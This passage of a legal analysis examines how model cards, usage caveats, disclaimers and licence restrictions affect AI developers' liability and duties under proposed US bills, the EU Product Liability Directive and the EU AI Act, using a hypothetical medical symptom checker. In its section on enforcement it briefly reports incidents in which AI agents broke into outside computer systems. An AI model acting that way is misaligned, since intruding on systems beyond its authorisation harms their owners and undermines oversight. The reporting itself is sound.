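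Two bills in Congress would go further, in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from civil claims over errors their AI made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, a specification of the model's intended behaviour, and documentation of known failures and suitable uses. It would have to update these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud.

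This bill comes closest to making a caveat shift liability by law, since it would make the professional responsible for errors that the developer had properly documented. That makes some sense for a doctor who can check the model's advice against their own judgement. It is less fair to a doctor who could not have detected the error, and an injured patient might then have nobody to sue, because a doctor who took reasonable care is not negligent. The bill would not help the developer of the symptom checker's model, since the patient used the checker without a professional, but it might if a nurse at the clinic had reviewed each answer.

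The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings, and the patient would no longer have to use cases about mushroom books and aeronautical charts to argue that a model is a product. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability, much as § 18 does for injuries from ordinary products. A deployer that substantially modified a system, or intentionally misused it, could be liable as a developer. The start-up's fine-tuning might well count as a substantial modification, but that alone would not free the company that trained the original model of liability.

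Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

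## Warnings and disclaimers in European product liability law

Unlike Congress, the European Union has decided that AI systems are products. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they took care. It has been in force since December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, but it works through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026.

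The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the directive's original date of 9 December. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that it was disputed whether software counted as a product under the old law. A developer that released its model in 2025 could therefore argue that only the old rules apply to it, even if a start-up builds the model into a new product in 2027.

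### Products, manufacturers and damage

*Liability for defective products* (2024), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, contains binding articles, along with recitals that explain how to read them. A claimant must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. According to recital 13, this covers AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, but not information. A company selling the symptom checker seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that its advice is only information, like the text of the American mushroom encyclopedia, because the recital refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", and the checker computes a new answer for each patient. The directive does not mention model weights. People use weights by running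 them, and the directive's definition of a component extends to any intangible item, which weakens any argument by a developer that weights are a file of numbers rather than software.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else make it, or presents it as their own by putting their name or trademark on it. The start-up is therefore the manufacturer of the symptom checker. If the clinic replaced the start-up's logo with its own, the clinic could also count as a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies another company's product outside that company's control and then supplies it commercially is a manufacturer as well. A statement in a model card that "deployers are responsible" does not change these definitions.

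Article 6 limits claims to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Companies cannot claim, and neither can people who have only lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The directive does not compensate those customers, but the patient with heart damage could claim medical costs and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

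### What a warning can show

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. They ask what the public at large may expect, not what a particular person expected.

A caveat is relevant here as evidence of what users could expect. Suppose the start-up sold a checker for skin rashes, with a clear notice that it could not assess other symptoms. The public could not expect it to diagnose a heart attack. But some people with chest pain would foreseeably use it anyway, and a court might still find it defective if it reassured them instead of declining to answer.

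Under recital 31, warnings cannot make an "otherwise defective product safe", and manufacturers cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A notice telling patients to see a doctor about anything serious would do little to make the real symptom checker safe, since patients use it to find out whether their symptoms are serious. Under Article 7, failing to prevent damage also counts against a product if preventing damage is its purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a checker that recommends rest for a heart attack seems similar.

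As in American law, a manufacturer can't make a use unforeseeable by prohibiting it. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. But Recital 46 refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", so a developer might argue that breaking its licence is not lawful. That reading would be strange, because it would let companies exempt themselves through their licences.

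### Proof and defences

The directive makes it easier to prove a claim about complex technology. Once the patient has shown the claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as internal tests of how the model answered questions about chest pain. If a company does not comply, the court presumes its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

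If the patient proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury when such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. According to recital 48, claimants need not explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The companies can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

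A specific caveat can help the patient. If a model card reported how often the model had missed heart attacks, the patient could use that figure to show the claim was plausible. Developers might respond by writing vaguer cards, but a court could still order them to disclose the test results.

Warning people is not among the defences listed in Article 11. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. The caveat "We have not tested this model on medical questions" is therefore no defence if a test would have revealed the problem.

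Article 13 further weakens the argument that a warning passes responsibility to others down the supply chain. If a defective product and a third party's conduct together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same. So if the original model was defective and its developer is liable, the start-up's decision to ignore the model card doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. A court may reduce the award if the patient was at fault, so a clear notice could matter if the patient saw it and carelessly ignored it.

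### Terms that exclude liability

A liability disclaimer has no effect on the patient's claim under the directive. Under Article 15, neither contract terms nor national laws may exclude or limit liability to the injured person, for example by capping the amount. A patient keeps the whole claim even if they clicked "I agree" before using the checker or their clinic accepted an "as is" licence. Companies can still use disclaimers against each other where national law allows it.

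Excluding the EU from a model's licence might protect a developer from liability better than any disclaimer. The directive applies to products supplied on the EU market, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place its product there. Tencent, whose image-model licence does not apply in the EU, could cite that exclusion as evidence that it stayed out of the EU market, a defence that does not depend on having warned users. A court might respond that Europeans could download the files as easily as anyone else.

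### Models from volunteers

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, change and redistribute it. Uploading it to an open repository does not in itself make the activity commercial, and non-profit organisations are normally exempt too. The directive does apply if the supplier charges a price. It also applies if the supplier takes personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

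It is less clear how the exemption applies to models that large companies give away. Free supply can still be commercial, and the recitals mention products that a company provides in a sponsoring campaign. Januschewsky, who builds software, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption, though he isn't certain. A company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services would probably not qualify either.

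If a company builds a volunteer's software into a commercial product, recital 15 of the directive makes the company, not the volunteer, liable for defects in that software. The volunteer's exemption does not depend on the warning, and the same warning would not exempt a business that released the model commercially. An injured person could still sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

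A use restriction might even weaken a volunteer's position. A behavioural-use licence that bans medical advice restricts the purposes for which people can run the model, so the model may not count as free and open-source software. A model released without its source code may not count either. The volunteer would probably escape liability anyway, because under the directive a product reaches the market only through a commercial activity.

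### Component makers and recourse

The maker of a commercial component has no such exemption. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, Article 8 lets the injured person claim from both the component's maker and the company that built it into the product. Each is liable for the full amount, though the person can collect it only once. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other through a right of recourse under national law.

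Suppose the patient's injury costs €200,000 and national law would split this equally between the start-up and the model's developer. If the start-up pays the patient, it can recover €100,000 from the developer. If it has validly waived that right, it bears the whole €200,000. But if the start-up is bankrupt, the patient can collect the full amount from the developer even if the start-up signed a waiver.

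Article 12 protects waivers that benefit small software makers, with the aim of supporting innovation by small firms. The supplier must have been a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market, which under EU rules means fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large group can't use the rule by setting up a tiny subsidiary. The manufacturer must agree to the waiver, so a sentence in a model card would not be enough, though a clause in a licence the manufacturer accepted might be.

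The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because companies could already agree to such waivers under ordinary contract law. If that is right, a larger developer may also be able to negotiate such a waiver, since Article 15 protects only the injured person.

### The symptom checker with two different suppliers

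Suppose a retired engineer trains the model at home, uploads it for free and writes "not for medical advice" on its card. The start-up fine-tunes the model and sells the checker to a clinic in Croatia in 2027. As the checker's manufacturer, the start-up is liable to the patient whether the fault came from the original model or the fine-tuning. The engineer is not liable to the patient under the directive, so the start-up has no right of recourse against the engineer under Article 14, which gives that right only against others who are liable under the directive.

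If the start-up goes bankrupt, the patient may get nothing. The clinic is at most a distributor, unless it put its own name on the checker. A distributor becomes liable when no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The clinic can easily name the start-up, even if the start-up is bankrupt. Member states may create compensation schemes for people in this position, but they don't have to.

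If an AI company releases the same model with the same card to win customers for its paid services, the start-up is still liable, but the patient may also have a claim against the AI company. If that company is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from whoever imported the model. When anyone can download the files, the start-up may be the only plausible importer.

If the start-up's fine-tuning caused the error, the AI company can argue that the defect arose after it released the model. This defence fails if the defect came from a substantial modification within the company's control, which under Article 4 includes modifications it authorised or consented to. A licence that lets everyone fine-tune the model for any purpose might look like consent. A ban on medical use would then help the company by showing that it had not consented to this modification. No court has ruled on the point,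 since the directive does not yet cover any product.

If the original model already underrated chest pain, the company would argue that nobody could expect a general language model to sort patients by urgency, and would cite the card as evidence. It could also blame the design of the checker, because the start-up chose a general model for medical work and left out a rule sending people with chest pain to emergency care. Article 11 gives component makers this defence, which resembles DuPont's argument about the design of the jaw implants.

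These arguments are fairly strong if the developer presented the model as a general writing tool, but much weaker if the developer advertised the model's scores on medical tests, because advertising is also part of a product's presentation.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI proposal

Many states seem likely to miss the deadline. Less than four months before it, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had shown no public progress. Germany, one of the twelve, has since finished. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had consulted on a draft, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

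People generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a state that misses the deadline for implementing the directive may therefore have to sue under the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The new national laws will also differ in places, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. For example, Finland's draft omits the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions for complex cases, and questions whether the directive allows this.

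In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive. It would have helped people bring negligence claims over AI by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). National law alone therefore still governs a negligence claim against a clinic that used the checker carelessly, or against the volunteer who made the model. It also governs most claims for purely financial losses.

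Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied in the parliamentary debate that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act mainly sets obligations for companies, and it gives an injured patient no right to compensation. Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026).

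## When a caveat changes duties under the EU AI Act

Most usage caveats have little effect on companies' duties under the AI Act. A few shift duties from one company to another, and some add to the duties of the company that wrote them.

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the finished software, such as the symptom checker. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. The upstream developer is therefore normally the model's provider, and the start-up is the checker's.

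### What model providers owe

The Act's duties for models apply only to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single calculations such as an addition) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much computation. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count even if its training exceeded that threshold. OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, therefore probably falls outside these rules. CLIP probably does too, because it generates neither text nor images.

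Providers of general-purpose models must prepare two sets of documents. The first is for the authorities, who receive it on request, and includes the model's architecture, training, data and energy use. The second is for downstream developers, and the provider must offer it without being asked. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this set includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, integration instructions and information about its training data. It should help developers understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act.

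Some caveats are therefore compulsory. A provider can choose which uses to forbid, but it must tell downstream developers what it has forbidden. Alibaba has a separate usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in their model cards. That omission would be hard to reconcile with this duty unless the models were exempt. A warning also can't replace the rest of the documentation. "We have not tested this model on medical questions" may be an honest entry, but the provider still has to describe how it trained the model and what it tested.

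Providers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The guidelines do not bind the courts and do not apply to liability law. But the Commission alone enforces the duties for models, and it has announced it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The open-source exemption

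A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the two sets of documents or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because an open licence reveals little about the training data.

To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use. The European Commission interprets this information as including at least the model's capabilities and limitations, the types of input and output it handles, and how to integrate it into a system. A notice of limitations is therefore a condition of the exemption. Many model cards on Hugging Face would not meet this condition, because they have only "More information needed" under the relevant heading. Most of their authors face little risk, though, because they are hobbyists or have only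 fine-tuned someone else's model.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Such risks are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate other models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

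A provider can contest this classification by showing that its model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. But under the guidelines, it can't escape the classification by arguing that safeguards have made a capable model safe enough. A ban on dangerous uses is at most a safeguard, so it can't change the classification, though the provider can count it among its measures to reduce the risks.

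### Licences that forfeit the exemption

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model
- a requirement for an additional licence above a certain number of users
- a requirement for separate commercial licences for particular uses

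Charging for the model also ends the exemption, although a provider may sell optional support. The guidelines treat collecting personal data as a form of charging, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. A developer that gates downloads on Hugging Face by asking for contact details may keep the exemption if it uses them only to screen out malicious users, but probably loses it if it adds them to a marketing list.

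Behavioural-use licences are harder to classify because the guidelines are not entirely consistent. Under one paragraph, a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from terms about attribution and redistribution. A later paragraph permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

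A ban on letting a model decide automatically who gets a hospital bed would probably pass, since it names a use and an obvious danger. The CompVis licence's ban on medical advice is more doubtful. It would prevent a symptom checker from dismissing chest pain, but it would also stop an app from explaining how to treat a blister. The Commission could find the ban disproportionate, or accept it because no simple rule separates safe medical advice from dangerous advice. A ban on "religious and political activities", like the one Hugging Face enforced in 2023, would probably fail.

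A developer can avoid the problem by giving advice in the model card instead of restricting use in the licence. The Commission is concerned that the provider might use its intellectual property rights to limit what people do with the model, and advice doesn't reserve any such right. A general-purpose model with an MIT licence could probably keep the exemption even if its card put all deployment out of scope, as CLIP's does, but it would lose the exemption if the licence set the same limit.

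A developer that loses the exemption has more paperwork to do, but the companies that build on its model benefit. A start-up may be entitled to better documentation from a developer with a restrictive licence than from one that uses Apache 2.0.

### Excluding the EU

A developer can shift a provider's duties to another company by excluding the EU market. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. The European Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider, even if the developer never did business in Europe. But if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU, the company that brings the product to Europe becomes the model's provider instead.

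The duties that the developer would have had fall to the other company instead. That company may find them very difficult to meet, because it has to document how someone else trained the model and summarise data it has never seen. The guidelines don't reduce its duties to match what it knows.

Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 excludes the EU. The model generates images from text, so it probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a poster-design app on the model and sells it in Paris. Tencent's exclusion, which also covers the model's output, seems clear enough to make the company the provider of both the app and the model. The company would also have broken the licence, if the licence binds it.

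Meta's exclusion for the multimodal Llama 4 models would probably fail the same test, because it still lets American companies sell products in Paris that are built on them. The models can therefore reach the European market with Meta's permission, so Meta would remain their provider.

The position is less clear if somebody in Paris downloads Tencent's model directly from Hugging Face. The guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market, and they describe the exclusion only for models supplied to companies elsewhere. Tencent could argue that it does not supply a market where it licenses nobody. The Commission could reply that a file anyone in Paris can download is available there, regardless of the licence. Tencent would have a better case if it blocked downloads from European addresses. Hugging Face would not become the provider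 in either case, because the guidelines treat the developer that uploads the model as the provider.

A failed exclusion could leave the developer worse off than no exclusion. An open-source licence has to be open to anyone, and the Commission warns against discriminating between people by country of origin. A developer that excludes Europeans therefore probably can't claim the open-source exemption. If the exclusion is also too unclear to shift the provider's duties to someone else, the developer would have to perform all of them.

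### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission considers a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to be the provider of the modified version only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose the original model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common way to estimate the computation is to multiply the two numbers together and then by six:

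6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The start-up fine-tunes the whole model on 100,000 medical consultations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, so it trains on 300 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 17,000 times too little. To reach the threshold in the same way, the start-up would need about 1.7 billion consultations.

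If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took to train, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. It is a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk. The start-up's computation is far below both.

The fixed numbers could matter to a larger company that retrains the same model using 10²³ FLOP. If the original developer has published its own compute figure, the company is well below the threshold of 2.4 × 10²³ and does not become a provider. If the figure is secret and nobody can estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10²² and the company becomes a provider. Whether a downstream company has provider duties can therefore depend on a number in the model card, while a warning about medical use in the same card has no effect on the test.

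A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must fulfill all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold, but expected that more would as companies used more computation.

### What a system is for

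A provider's statements matter more under the rules for systems, because the strictest duties apply to high-risk systems and the provider's stated purpose helps determine which systems are high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. It can also be high-risk because it is meant for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as employment and education.

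The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose which may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The intended purpose largely decides whether a system is high-risk. If it is, Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.

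Providers therefore have an incentive to write "not for high-risk use" in their terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that exclusion would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Any limits would have to appear "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all of the provider's materials.

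Suppose a company sells an office assistant whose terms prohibit using it to screen job applicants, but a video on the company's website shows a manager using it to rank CVs. Annex III covers recruitment, so the assistant would be high-risk despite the terms. It would also be high-risk if the company presented it as suitable for almost anything without mentioning recruitment, particularly if recruiters could foreseeably use it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may set a high bar for providers.

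Providers could object that this stretches the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends and specifies. A provider that doesn't mention recruitment hasn't specified it as a use. The draft also relies partly on which uses are foreseeable, although the Act defines foreseeable use outside the intended purpose separately. The Commission's position still makes sense as policy, because a company could otherwise avoid the rules by being vague. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

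Caveats have less influence on what counts as a safety component. Under the European Commission's draft, a component can qualify because its provider intends it to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people. The second ground doesn't depend on the provider's intentions, so software that times a lift's doors can still be a safety component if a fault could injure someone, even if the company describes it as an efficiency feature.

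Use restrictions play a similar role in the Act's bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added the ban on "nudifier" systems and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A system not intended for either purpose is still banned if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Usage restrictions are among the possible safeguards, along with filters and training a model to refuse. But the safeguards must demonstrably work, even against foreseeable attempts to get around them. AI Forensics' test apps on Hugging Face suggest that a policy alone would rarely achieve this, since people sent them sexual requests despite a notice about what not to submit. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, providers are likewise expected to exclude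 banned uses in their terms and also to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

### When somebody changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act determines when another company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The European Commission's draft lists three ways this can happen: the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

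Suppose a software company sells a chatbot for booking appointments, and a clinic reconfigures it to sort patients by urgency. If the new use is high-risk, the clinic becomes the provider. The software company is no longer the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) normally requires it to cooperate with the clinic by supplying information, technical access and other help. The company does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should change the chatbot into a high-risk system.

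The clinic became the provider by changing the system's purpose, and would have done so even without this caveat. The caveat does remove the duty to assist the clinic, which may need that help to show that the system is safe. The caveat therefore would not prevent an unwise conversion, but could make it harder to carry out properly.

The wording of Article 25(2) is also awkward. Where the exception applies, the whole paragraph does not, including the sentence that ends the first company's role as provider. Taken literally, this means that a company that ruled out high-risk use would remain a provider, while one that said nothing would not. The legislators can hardly have intended this, since the exception goes on to mention only the duty to hand over documentation. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

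The exception helps only a company whose system was not high-risk in the first place. If the software company's advertisements had shown its chatbot assessing chest pain, the Commission's reasoning about contradictory terms would apply. The chatbot would have been high-risk when the clinic bought it, and the software company would have been responsible for its compliance from the start.

Article 25(2) also concerns systems rather than models. A developer that publishes only a model's weights does not escape its own duties by writing "do not use in high-risk systems" on the model card. Under Article 25(4), companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this as a general responsibility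 of any third-party supplier. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the requirement would work when a start-up downloads a model anonymously, because the developer doesn't know there is anyone to make an agreement with.

Once a system is high-risk, its instructions can create duties for deployers, the people who use it, because Article 26 requires them to follow those instructions. If a start-up's instructions require a nurse to review every answer about chest pain, a clinic that skips the review may break the law. Ignoring the same sentence in a model card would not have that effect. The instruction adds to the clinic's responsibility without reducing the start-up's own duty to make the system safe.

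### Dates and enforcement

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems only days before many of them were due to apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it entered into force. The main dates are now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
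| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems with uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

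High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally covered only after a significant change to their design, though systems meant for public authorities have separate deadlines. The guidelines on classification were still a draft when the Commission's consultation closed on 23 July 2026. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

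For models, the Commission can now request information, run its own evaluations, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million.

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when its AI Office sent model providers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that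 they went to dozens of companies.

They followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be much less effective for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

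In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

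These questions were about what the companies' models had done, not about their usage caveats. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream developers. This may be more relevant to them, since the Act lets them file a complaint if they believe a model provider has broken its duties. A start-up that has never received the documentation it needs can therefore complain to the AI Office as well as to its supplier.

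### The symptom checker under the Act

Suppose the start-up sells its checker to a clinic in Croatia. The start-up's marketing makes the checker's purpose plainly medical. If the terms describe the checker's answers as "general information only", they contradict the marketing and would not change the intended purpose under the draft guidelines.

The checker is probably high-risk as a medical device. According to the European Commission's draft, software can itself be a regulated product, and EU medical device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The high-risk rules would then apply from 2 August 2028. But Annex III also lists systems for the triage of emergency patients. If a checker that sorts people with chest pain belongs in that category, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027.

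If the start-up sold the checker before the relevant date, the grace period might apply until the start-up significantly changed the design. Medical device law would apply in the meantime. The Commission may also remove some of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices if device law already provides equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the two sets of rules overlap.

The model developer's duties depend on the kind of caveat it wrote. If it released the model under Apache 2.0 with "not for medical advice" on the card, the caveat has almost no effect on those duties. The developer is still the model's provider. It is exempt from preparing documentation for the start-up if it meets the other conditions, one of which is publishing the model's limitations. A card that reported how often the model missed heart attacks would do more to satisfy that condition than the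 bare warning.

If the developer put the ban in the licence instead, the Commission might consider it a reasonable safety term, or might decide that the licence was no longer open-source. In the second case, the developer would have to give documentation to downstream developers, possibly including companies whose products it had tried to forbid.

If the licence excluded the EU, the result would depend on how the start-up obtained the model. A Boston start-up that built the checker there and sold it in Croatia would become the provider of both the model and the checker. A Zagreb start-up that downloaded the files directly could argue that the developer had placed the model on the EU market by leaving it available there.

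The clinic is a deployer and must follow the start-up's instructions once the high-risk rules apply. If it puts its own name on the checker, it takes over the provider's duties, but in this case the Act lets the two companies agree in a contract that the start-up will keep them. A notice on the clinic's website would not be enough to leave those duties with the start-up.
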